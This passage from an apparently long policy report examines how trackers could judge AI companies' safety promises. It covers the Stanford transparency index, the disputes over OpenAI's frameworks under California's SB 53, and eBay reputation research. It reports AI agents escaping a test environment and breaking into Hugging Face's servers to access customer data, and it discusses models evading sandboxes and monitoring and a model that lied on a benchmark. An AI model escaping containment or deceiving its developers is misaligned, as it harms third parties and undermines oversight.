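The team sent all thirteen companies, including those that hadn't written a report, their draft scores with reasons and gave them a week for a first response. Many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, a company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. The average draft score must therefore have been about 31, so nearly a quarter of the average final score came from this stage. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

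Wan and colleagues don't separate the points that came from correcting the scorers' mistakes from those that came from new disclosures. If a scorer had missed a document, the draft was wrong, but if the company published something new in reply, the draft had been right and the index had changed the company's behaviour. A tracker should record which of these happened each time a verdict changes.

There were probably many mistakes to correct. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the team also used an AI agent to search for evidence. For each company, on average, the agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check everything it found. A tracker that marks a promise broken because its staff found no evidence that it was kept would rely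 on much the same kind of search.

Letting companies contest scores biases the scores upward, because companies have much more reason to challenge a wrong "no" than to point out a wrong "yes". The team adjusted a few scores to apply its standards consistently across companies, which may catch some wrong "yes" scores. A better remedy would be to let outside critics contest the draft scores too.

Companies with more staff time can also argue for more points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored about 54 on average, and the other six about 25. Some of that gap must be because open companies are more willing to take part, but the index's own team concludes that effort considerably affects scores. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Some of that fall may reflect less cooperation with the index rather than less openness towards the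 public.

A company can avoid being scored by refusing to take part. Stanford's team left out Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple after they declined, but scored Anthropic, xAI and four others without their help because those six are important. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. A tracker should choose its companies by a fixed rule and include those that don't cooperate, as the Future of Life Institute does.

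The team also discloses outside ties. One of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the paper reports that companies which signed the code score about 11 points higher. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, according to the paper. These ties would be more worrying if the team graded by overall impression. Because it uses yes-or-no questions and published reports, anyone who suspects favouritism can check the particular answer.

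### Whether scores change behaviour

Model security provides the strongest evidence that the index changes what companies disclose. At the end of 2024, eleven of the sixteen White House signatories had published nothing about it. A year later, eight of the thirteen companies in the Stanford index disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The two counts cover different groups of companies and use different standards, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that companies can often say more about security without helping thieves.

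The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and then fell to 41 in 2025. The 17-point drop doesn't measure how much transparency declined, because the indicators changed. The 2025 index added 55 new indicators, left only 9 unchanged, and made some of the rest stricter, so an equally open company would probably have scored lower. Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

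The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about a model's data and risks before building on it. If so, those customers give companies a commercial reason to disclose this information, which a public ranking alone may not do. Amazon, which they also classed as business-focused, scored only 39, so customer demand can't be the whole explanation.

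### Why raters disagree

Finance researchers have studied disagreement between raters much more thoroughly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. An investor could therefore get quite different ratings of the same company from different agencies.

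The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and traced the disagreement to three causes. Measurement (how an agency assesses a given subject) accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope (which subjects it includes) for 38%, and weight (how much each subject counts) for only 6%. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in individual categories.

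If AI raters behave similarly, the Future of Life Institute would gain little by fixing the weights within each domain. It would gain more by having reviewers score each indicator against a written standard, because the rater effect is a particular risk when someone who already has an opinion of Anthropic or xAI grades a whole domain at once. The Stanford questions reduce this risk, but they miss much that an expert would notice, such as whether a published risk evaluation was any good.

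Eight companies appear in both indices, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.79. That is fairly high, but the sample is small and the assessments were about a year apart. DeepSeek's rank differs most. It is fourth of the eight on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and seventh on the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek published a lot about how it built its model and almost nothing about how it monitors the model's use, and the Transparency Index has many more questions about how models are built than about how their use is monitored.

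## The dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework

Neither index gives verdicts on particular promises. The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul commitments, did so twice in 2026, both times accusing OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. These accusations are more serious than a low grade because a large AI company that breaks its framework may also be breaking California law.

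### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power and have revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether it does. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

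The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a company that breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a safety incident or makes a prohibited statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine, so a watchdog that finds a breach can publish its evidence but must rely on the attorney general to act.

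Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, they lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith from the ban on misleading statements. The penalty section contains no such exemption for breaking the framework itself. A company that sincerely misread its own framework might therefore be excused for wrongly saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

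In the earlier model, L is what a company loses when a tracker records a broken promise. With SB 53, L = R + sF, where R is the damage to the company's reputation, F is the fine, and s is the chance that a recorded breach leads to a fine. If F is $1 million and s is one in ten, sF is $100,000. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project. A fine of this size adds almost nothing to L, though the publicity of a lawsuit could add a good deal to R.

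Companies also choose what to put in the framework. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who sees this as arguably a strength of the law, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. But a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards. A tracker must therefore check which of a company's documents are enforceable under the law before calling a broken promise illegal.

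### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI lacked the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required. A misaligned model works against its developers, for instance by deceiving them or hiding what it can do.

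The argument turns on one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). These are the parts that matter.

| Part of the row | OpenAI's wording or its substance | Mentions long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for "High" | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | No |
| Risk from attackers | Criminals and others could automate and scale up cyberattacks | No |
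| Risk from the model itself | A model that gets past sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks" | Yes |
| Safeguards against attackers | Protection against misuse, for external deployment | No |
| Safeguards against the model itself | "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" | No |

OpenAI said that the misalignment safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

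OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each one addresses a particular risk. Misalignment safeguards address the risk that a model evades OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI described that risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the model can't act alone for long, these safeguards have little to protect against.

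The critics still have the better reading. A condition would naturally appear in the threshold or the safeguard itself, and neither mentions autonomy. OpenAI limited this safeguard to large-scale internal deployment, so it could easily have added a second limit. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Calvin isn't neutral, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53, but anyone can check his reading against the table.

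OpenAI never claimed to have met the standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for about five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so a harmful action might not be caught in time to stop it. The company acknowledged in the system card that this wasn't adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. A tracker that recorded a breach here would be relying on evidence from OpenAI itself, not inferring a breach from the company's silence.

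The wording also makes internal use the trigger, whereas news coverage focused on the public release. If OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely in January, any breach began then. A tracker should ask OpenAI when that wide use began.

### Who has to prove autonomy

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone still has to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Fortune that the model hadn't demonstrated it on proxy evaluations and that internal experts agreed. But the company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for it and "had to lean on" proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks.

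Some evidence pointed the other way. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also reported that a US government testing centre had seen GPT-5.3-Codex still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Neither fact proves the model could have carried out a cyberattack unaided, especially as the centre's experts were using it at the time.

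OpenAI gave the model a High cyber rating because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold, but on autonomy it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had applied its cyber standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework, since a company without a robust test can hardly rule the ability out.

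In court, the attorney general would normally have to prove a breach. A tracker doesn't have to use the same rule, because it can't impose a fine and the company holds most of the evidence. It would be fairer for the accuser to show what the text required and that the company didn't do it, and for the company to show that any exception it relies on applied. Otherwise a company could benefit from not developing a test.

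By that standard, the Midas Project's February claim is sound as a claim about the published framework. A tracker should mark the commitment "broken" based on its wording and print OpenAI's reading beside the verdict. Accepting that reading would at most change the verdict to "cannot be determined", because OpenAI's proxies don't settle whether the model had the autonomy in question. Only a court can decide whether OpenAI also violated SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

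Clearer wording would have helped, but it wouldn't have prevented every dispute. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework prohibited it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The numerical limit makes the breach much easier to see, but xAI argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. On Gallagher's account, the rule contained no such exception.

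Fortune's coverage of the February claim also shows how much it matters where a company's response appears. On the day it published the story, Fortune kept the allegation but moved OpenAI's statement that it was complying with the law higher up, and changed the headline so that people who read nothing else would know OpenAI disputed the allegation. It also clarified that OpenAI's note in the system card was meant to explain wording the company considered ambiguous. Fortune listed these changes at the end of the article, which is good practice.

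### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF). The company wrote that for the purposes of California's law, SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". It kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond legal requirements. A breach of the Preparedness Framework after May might therefore break a promise without violating SB 53.

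The Midas Project's September claim concerned the new document. The group said OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's framework sorts risks into four categories and uses tiers to describe how dangerous a model is. The company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

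That answer doesn't address the claim. If OpenAI told California that the new document is its framework under SB 53, it has to follow that document, whichever one it considers the foundation. It is less clear what the document required. OpenAI wrote, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". This could commit the company to using tiers whenever it reasonably can, or leave it free to decide each time that tiers aren't appropriate. The sentence is also about estimating risks, and a company could estimate a tier without publishing it.

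A tracker should have separate entries for OpenAI's commitment to assess the models using the tiers and for any commitment to publish the results. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's public reports whether it used the tiers. Whether it had to publish the results also depends on SB 53. The Assembly committee's analysis indicates that legislators exempted risk assessments from public disclosure only for models that developers use internally, and OpenAI had released all three of these models to customers or the public. However, a summary of its assessment might satisfy the law without using the word "tier".

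The claim is also stronger for some categories than for others.

| Risk category | Tiers in the May framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High and Critical, which closely match tiers 2 and 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons only |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
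| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls mostly "exploratory" | Levels for AI self-improvement, which cover part of it |

OpenAI can't easily argue that assigning a tier for cyber offence was impracticable. It announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is defined in almost the same words as tier 3. An informed reader could therefore work out the tier, so leaving it out did little harm. OpenAI couldn't have assigned a tier for manipulation, since it hadn't defined any.

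Loss of control is the most important gap. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and it defined three tiers for it. The most advanced tier describes a model that can evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. Readers of the Astra system card would want to know how close the model was to that tier, and a rating for self-improvement doesn't show that. OpenAI's best defence is that it had called most of these tiers exploratory, so it might not have considered them practicable yet. But it should say so, because it wrote the exception it is relying on and only it knows how it applied that exception.

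A fair verdict on the September claim would be "cannot be determined" for the promise to use the tiers, with a note that OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing its assessment for loss of control. The case is weaker than February's because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it did, whereas in February OpenAI had publicly described how its monitoring fell short. It is true and worth reporting that OpenAI published no risk tiers, but the evidence doesn't establish that it broke the law three times.

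Astra's rating should have its own entry in a tracker. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections before releasing Astra. Whoever maintains the tracker would need to find out which version of the framework applied and whether OpenAI specified such safeguards before it continued development.

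### The Hugging Face incident and the lawsuit

By September, OpenAI was also facing questions about an actual loss of control. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets.

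Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards at issue in February. The incident closely resembled a risk listed in OpenAI's own table, a model getting past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it, so the safeguards are harder to dismiss as a technicality. It can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because it involved different, experimental models.

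OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

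California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights shared by a community. It does not cite SB 53, so the suit is not, on its face, an attempt to collect that law's penalties. SB 53 could still become relevant, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

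The choice of law also changes the fines. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. The state would need to prove 200 violations by each defendant to reach $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. But it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Both could matter far more to OpenAI than the fines.

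Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing dangerous models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That resembles the Midas Project's claims, but the quoted sentence doesn't name the policies, so a tracker shouldn't cite it as support for either claim. There is also no evidence that the Midas Project's work led to the suit. The investigation Bonta announced was about the attack on Hugging Face.

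OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

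The complaint also gives a rare indication of how much a tracker may miss. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If both counts use the same definition, a tracker working from public documents would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. Even the subpoena may not have produced a full account, because Bonta says OpenAI withheld detailed information and responded largely with public material and redacted messages.

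The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can also act on broken promises because it has the power to stop deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be liable even in a state with no AI safety law. In October 2026, the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These demands are part of an investigation and aren't findings that either company deceived anyone, so a tracker shouldn't change a verdict because of them.

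### Letter and intent

OpenAI has also made promises directly to California. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta that let it restructure but kept the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the for-profit company. A year later, critics who had written to Bonta that the board was not independent enough published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on the deal.

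One of the terms required the foundation to appoint, within a year, a director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That made two such directors out of eleven. According to the report card, OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

Splitting the verdict is useful because "kept" alone would hide the fact that nine of the eleven directors still serve both organisations, and "broken" would be false. But calling the appointment last-minute weakens the part about wording, since the appointment came almost seven weeks before the deadline. The part about intent also needs better evidence. The argument that the deal was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit is reasonable, but California could have demanded a mostly independent board and asked for only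 one more independent director.

The report card's verdict on safety is less careful. It says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams, but the relevant term of the deal, as the report card describes it, required OpenAI to staff and fund a safety committee properly. The report card cites other watchdogs who doubt that OpenAI has done so. Those doubts may be justified, but a reader could easily mistake a list of worrying decisions for proof that OpenAI broke this term.

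OpenAI appealed to intent in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because the wording of its framework was against it, and the report card did the same because the wording of the memorandum favoured OpenAI. Anyone losing an argument about wording has a reason to do this, so a tracker should base its verdict on the text and discuss intent in a separate note. It should also give more weight to evidence of intent from before the dispute. Such evidence could be 2025 guidance to OpenAI's staff explaining that the misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy or, for the report card's case, a statement Bonta made when he signed the deal that he expected most of the foundation's directors to be independent of the company.

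## Ratings in online marketplaces

The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks concerned a few sentences and remain unsettled. Online marketplaces involve much simpler promises. A seller describes an item, and the buyer opens the parcel and leaves a rating that reports whether the description was true. Economists have studied these ratings for over twenty years, mostly on eBay, so we know far more about how they work and fail than about any tracker of AI companies.

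### What a good record is worth

On eBay the buyer normally pays first and then has to trust a stranger to ship the goods. If buyers can't tell honest sellers from cheats, they will offer everyone a low price, and the honest sellers will leave. Feedback helps because the next buyer can see how earlier buyers fared. In eBay's original system, each side could rate the other positive, neutral or negative after a sale. The listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of different users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

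Ratings keep sellers honest only if a good score earns them something. Sellers with good scores may also write better listings or have better goods, so a simple comparison of prices can't isolate the value of the score itself. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards, had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no record and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. In each pair, one lot was chosen at random to be sold under his established name, and the other was sold under a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and service.

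The researchers dropped two pairs because Swanson had listed them at mismatched prices. In the other 198, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those under the new names. After allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about -1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from returning customers, who were more common among bidders on the established name's lots and may have trusted their own experience more than the score.

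In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and compared them with new accounts that had none, using 35 pairs of lots. The accounts without negative ratings sold 16 lots and the others sold 14, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. Yet early complaints did predict problems in earlier eBay data. Among sellers with short records, 2.5% of sales went badly if the seller already had one complaint, compared with 0.7% if the seller had none.

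Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details. The listing showed only the net score, which was about the same for both groups. They cite a later study in which the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. Thirty-five pairs are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result is a good reason for a tracker to list broken promises on its main page for each company instead of showing only an average there.

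### Retaliation

Sellers received negative feedback only about 1% of the time. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) cites an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. The gap exists partly because buyers who left negative feedback could expect to receive it in return.

Bolton and colleagues found signs of retaliation by sellers in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left neutral or negative feedback, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. The order wouldn't matter so much if both sides were only reacting to a bad transaction.

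The researchers compared two remedies. One hid both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, made this change in 2005, and the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers also received fewer ratings, probably because a user could no longer encourage a good rating by giving one first. The other remedy added a rating that only buyers could give.

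Bolton and colleagues tested the buyer-only rating and hidden ratings with 192 students in a simulated auction market, where sellers chose the quality of what they delivered. Under the old rules, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The buyer-only rating increased those gains by 27%. Hidden ratings increased them by 16%, but this increase could have been due to chance.

eBay introduced the buyer-only ratings in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used the buyer-only ratings, which eBay had left unchanged, to see how sellers responded to the second reform. Sellers with relatively poor ratings tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers', which suggests that some had started treating buyers better.

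AI companies can also retaliate, for instance by withholding their next unreleased model from an outside tester who criticized them. eBay publishes the ratings that only buyers can give as averages, so that sellers can't identify who rated them poorly. The Future of Life Institute similarly keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

eBay also let a buyer and seller agree to withdraw a negative rating, to encourage sellers to put things right. In laboratory markets, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that this option made conflicts worse, because traders distorted their ratings strategically, and trust fell. A tracker should therefore correct a verdict when a company produces evidence, but never remove one as part of a settlement.

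### Unhappy buyers who say nothing

Many dissatisfied buyers leave no rating. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis therefore measured seller quality by "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each have 60 positive ratings and no negative ones, but one made 80 sales and the other 150. Both score 100% on the usual measure, which counts only rated sales, but their effective scores are 75% and 40%.

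Nosko and Tadelis then changed eBay's search rankings so that some buyers saw more of the sellers who did well on this measure. Those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Buyers also tend to judge the whole marketplace by one bad purchase, so a careless seller hurts other sellers' business. A prominent broken promise by one AI company could similarly make people doubt promises its competitors are keeping.

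Silence is weaker evidence of a problem for an AI company than for a marketplace seller. Over hundreds of sales, sellers have roughly similar shares of buyers who forget to leave a rating, so a seller whose buyers leave unusually few ratings probably has a problem. An AI company's silence about one promise could just as easily reflect caution about security. A tracker should still publish the full count, because "six kept, one broken, eight cannot be determined" is much more informative than "six of seven kept".

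### Rising scores and fake reviews

Ratings also tend to drift upwards. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average seller ratings became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Some raters may have been happier, but in an earlier working paper on one marketplace, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35–45% of the increase there to lower standards.

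They attribute the drift to what a rater might face after giving a bad rating, such as an argument with the seller or guilt about hurting someone's business. Once most sellers have five stars, four stars look bad, so a rater who wants to avoid doing harm gives five, which makes four stars look even worse. When the marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback, raters were candid while it was private and became more generous once it was public.

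A tracker's staff could become more lenient in the same way, especially if they deal with the same company every month. To check, the tracker could mix a few old cases, with names and dates removed, into each year's new ones and see whether they get milder verdicts than they did originally.

Fake reviews are a more deliberate problem. Luca and Zervas's *Fake It Till You Make It* found that Yelp's software had filtered out roughly 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. Boston University reported this as "at least 16 percent of the reviews are fake", which is too strong because a filter can catch honest reviews and miss fake ones. Restaurants trying to offset bad reviews cheated most, and chains were the least likely to cheat. Some restaurants also posted fake negative reviews of their competitors.

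Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, estimated the extent of fake hotel reviews by comparing TripAdvisor with Expedia, without identifying individual fakes. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a stay through its site. If hotels with more reason to cheat do better on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia than other hotels do, faking is the likely cause. Hotels had an average of 120 TripAdvisor reviews. The researchers estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than one with no neighbour.

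AI trackers don't usually count votes from the public, so a company can't improve its record by inventing customers. But competitors could submit false tips to a tracker that accepts them anonymously. Expedia's solution would also suit AI trackers. Anyone may submit a claim, but it should affect a verdict only if a document or checkable fact supports it.

### Starting again under a new name

A seller with a terrible record can open a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this with a simple game. Two strangers who cooperate get 1 each. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1, and if both cheat they get nothing. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore gains 1. If the cheater's next partner punishes it, the cheater gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. With a chance α of leaving before the next round, the expected loss is 2(1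 − α), so honesty pays when:

2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2

Traders can escape punishment for bad behavior by taking a new name, because the next partner sees only a newcomer. Marketplaces can discourage this by treating newcomers poorly until they earn some trust, though this is hard on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that if a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. An entry fee would also discourage name changes, but it would keep some people out. Friedman and Resnick also propose issuing each person only one identity for a given marketplace.

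A large AI company can't change its identity as easily as a marketplace seller can, but it can rename its policies, move a promise into a new document or transfer work to a subsidiary. The tracker should attach each entry to the company and carry it over to any successor. A company founded by people who left another one is harder to treat fairly. It should start with a blank record, and the tracker shouldn't count a blank record as a good one.

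### Turning a record into a number

Suppose one company has kept nine promises and broken one, while another has kept its only promise. Percentages put the second company first, 100% to 90%, although there is hardly any evidence about it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that takes the amount of evidence into account. It starts from the assumption that a company's chance of keeping a promise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After some promises have come due, the expected chance that it keeps the next one is:

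(kept + 1) / (kept + broken + 2)

The first company gets 10/12, or 0.83, and the second gets 2/3, or 0.67. A company with no record gets 0.5. A partly kept promise can count as half kept and half broken.

The formula is easy to manipulate if every promise counts the same. A company that has kept two important promises and broken three could raise its score by making and keeping minor ones, such as publishing a monthly newsletter or holding a safety seminar.

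| Record | Kept | Broken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important promises only | 2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| With 17 trivial promises kept | 19 | 3 | 0.83 |
| With each trivial promise counted as 1/20 | 2.85 | 3 | 0.49 |

Seventeen trivial promises bring the company level with one that kept nine out of ten. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each rating by the value of the transaction, and the last row uses a similar weighting. The company would then need 340 trivial promises to reach 0.83. A company could still manage that with enough patience or software, so a tracker should also cap the total weight of trivial promises. It should set each weight when it opens the entry, before anyone knows whether the company will keep the promise.

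A company can also raise its score by hiding evidence. If the company with nine kept promises conceals its one breach, and the tracker leaves out promises whose outcome it can't determine, the score rises from 0.83 to 0.91. No weighting can fix this, which is another reason to print the number of undetermined promises beside the score.

Giving older entries less weight makes the score reflect recent conduct. Suppose a company breaks a promise and then keeps one in each of the next three years. If each entry loses half its weight every year, the breach now counts as 1/8 and the kept promises as 1.75 in total. The score is 0.71, compared with 0.67 if every entry keeps its full weight. But a company that kept one promise every year would never score above 0.75, because its old successes would fade too. Halving the weight every year is probably too fast for companies that make so few important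 promises.

The formula also assumes that a company's reliability never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out about the basic model. A new chief executive or a close race with a competitor could easily change it. The score also treats all promises as equally tempting to break. Jøsang and Ismail, for example, describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales.

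### Why good reputations fade

A long record of kept promises can also weaken the incentive to stay honest. Under the beta score, breaking a promise lowers a company's score from 0.67 to 0.50 if it has kept one promise before, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 if it has kept 99.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved a related result in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. In their model, the public thinks a company might be the kind that always keeps its word, but the company is actually an opportunist imitating that kind. The public sees only noisy evidence of what the company does. When people are nearly convinced that the company always keeps its word, they attribute one bad sign to bad luck, so the company can cheat with little damage to its reputation. But if it keeps cheating, bad signs accumulate faster than bad luck can explain, and the public eventually becomes almost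 certain that the company is an opportunist.

The theorem holds only if the company's character stays the same and evidence, however noisy, keeps arriving. It also puts no limit on how long the result takes. The public may need far more evidence than a few AI promises can provide, and a company could do serious damage in the meantime.

One way to stop long records from protecting sellers is to show only recent ratings. Dellarocas analysed a system like eBay's that shows only the totals of recent positive and negative ratings, and found that it can sustain high levels of cooperation indefinitely. Showing a longer or more detailed history does no better. However, ratings in that model serve only to make sellers try harder. A tracker's readers also want to know what kind of company they are dealing with, and a broken promise from five years ago may help them judge that. The tracker could therefore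 show recent entries first and keep the old ones available.

### A dozen companies with few promises

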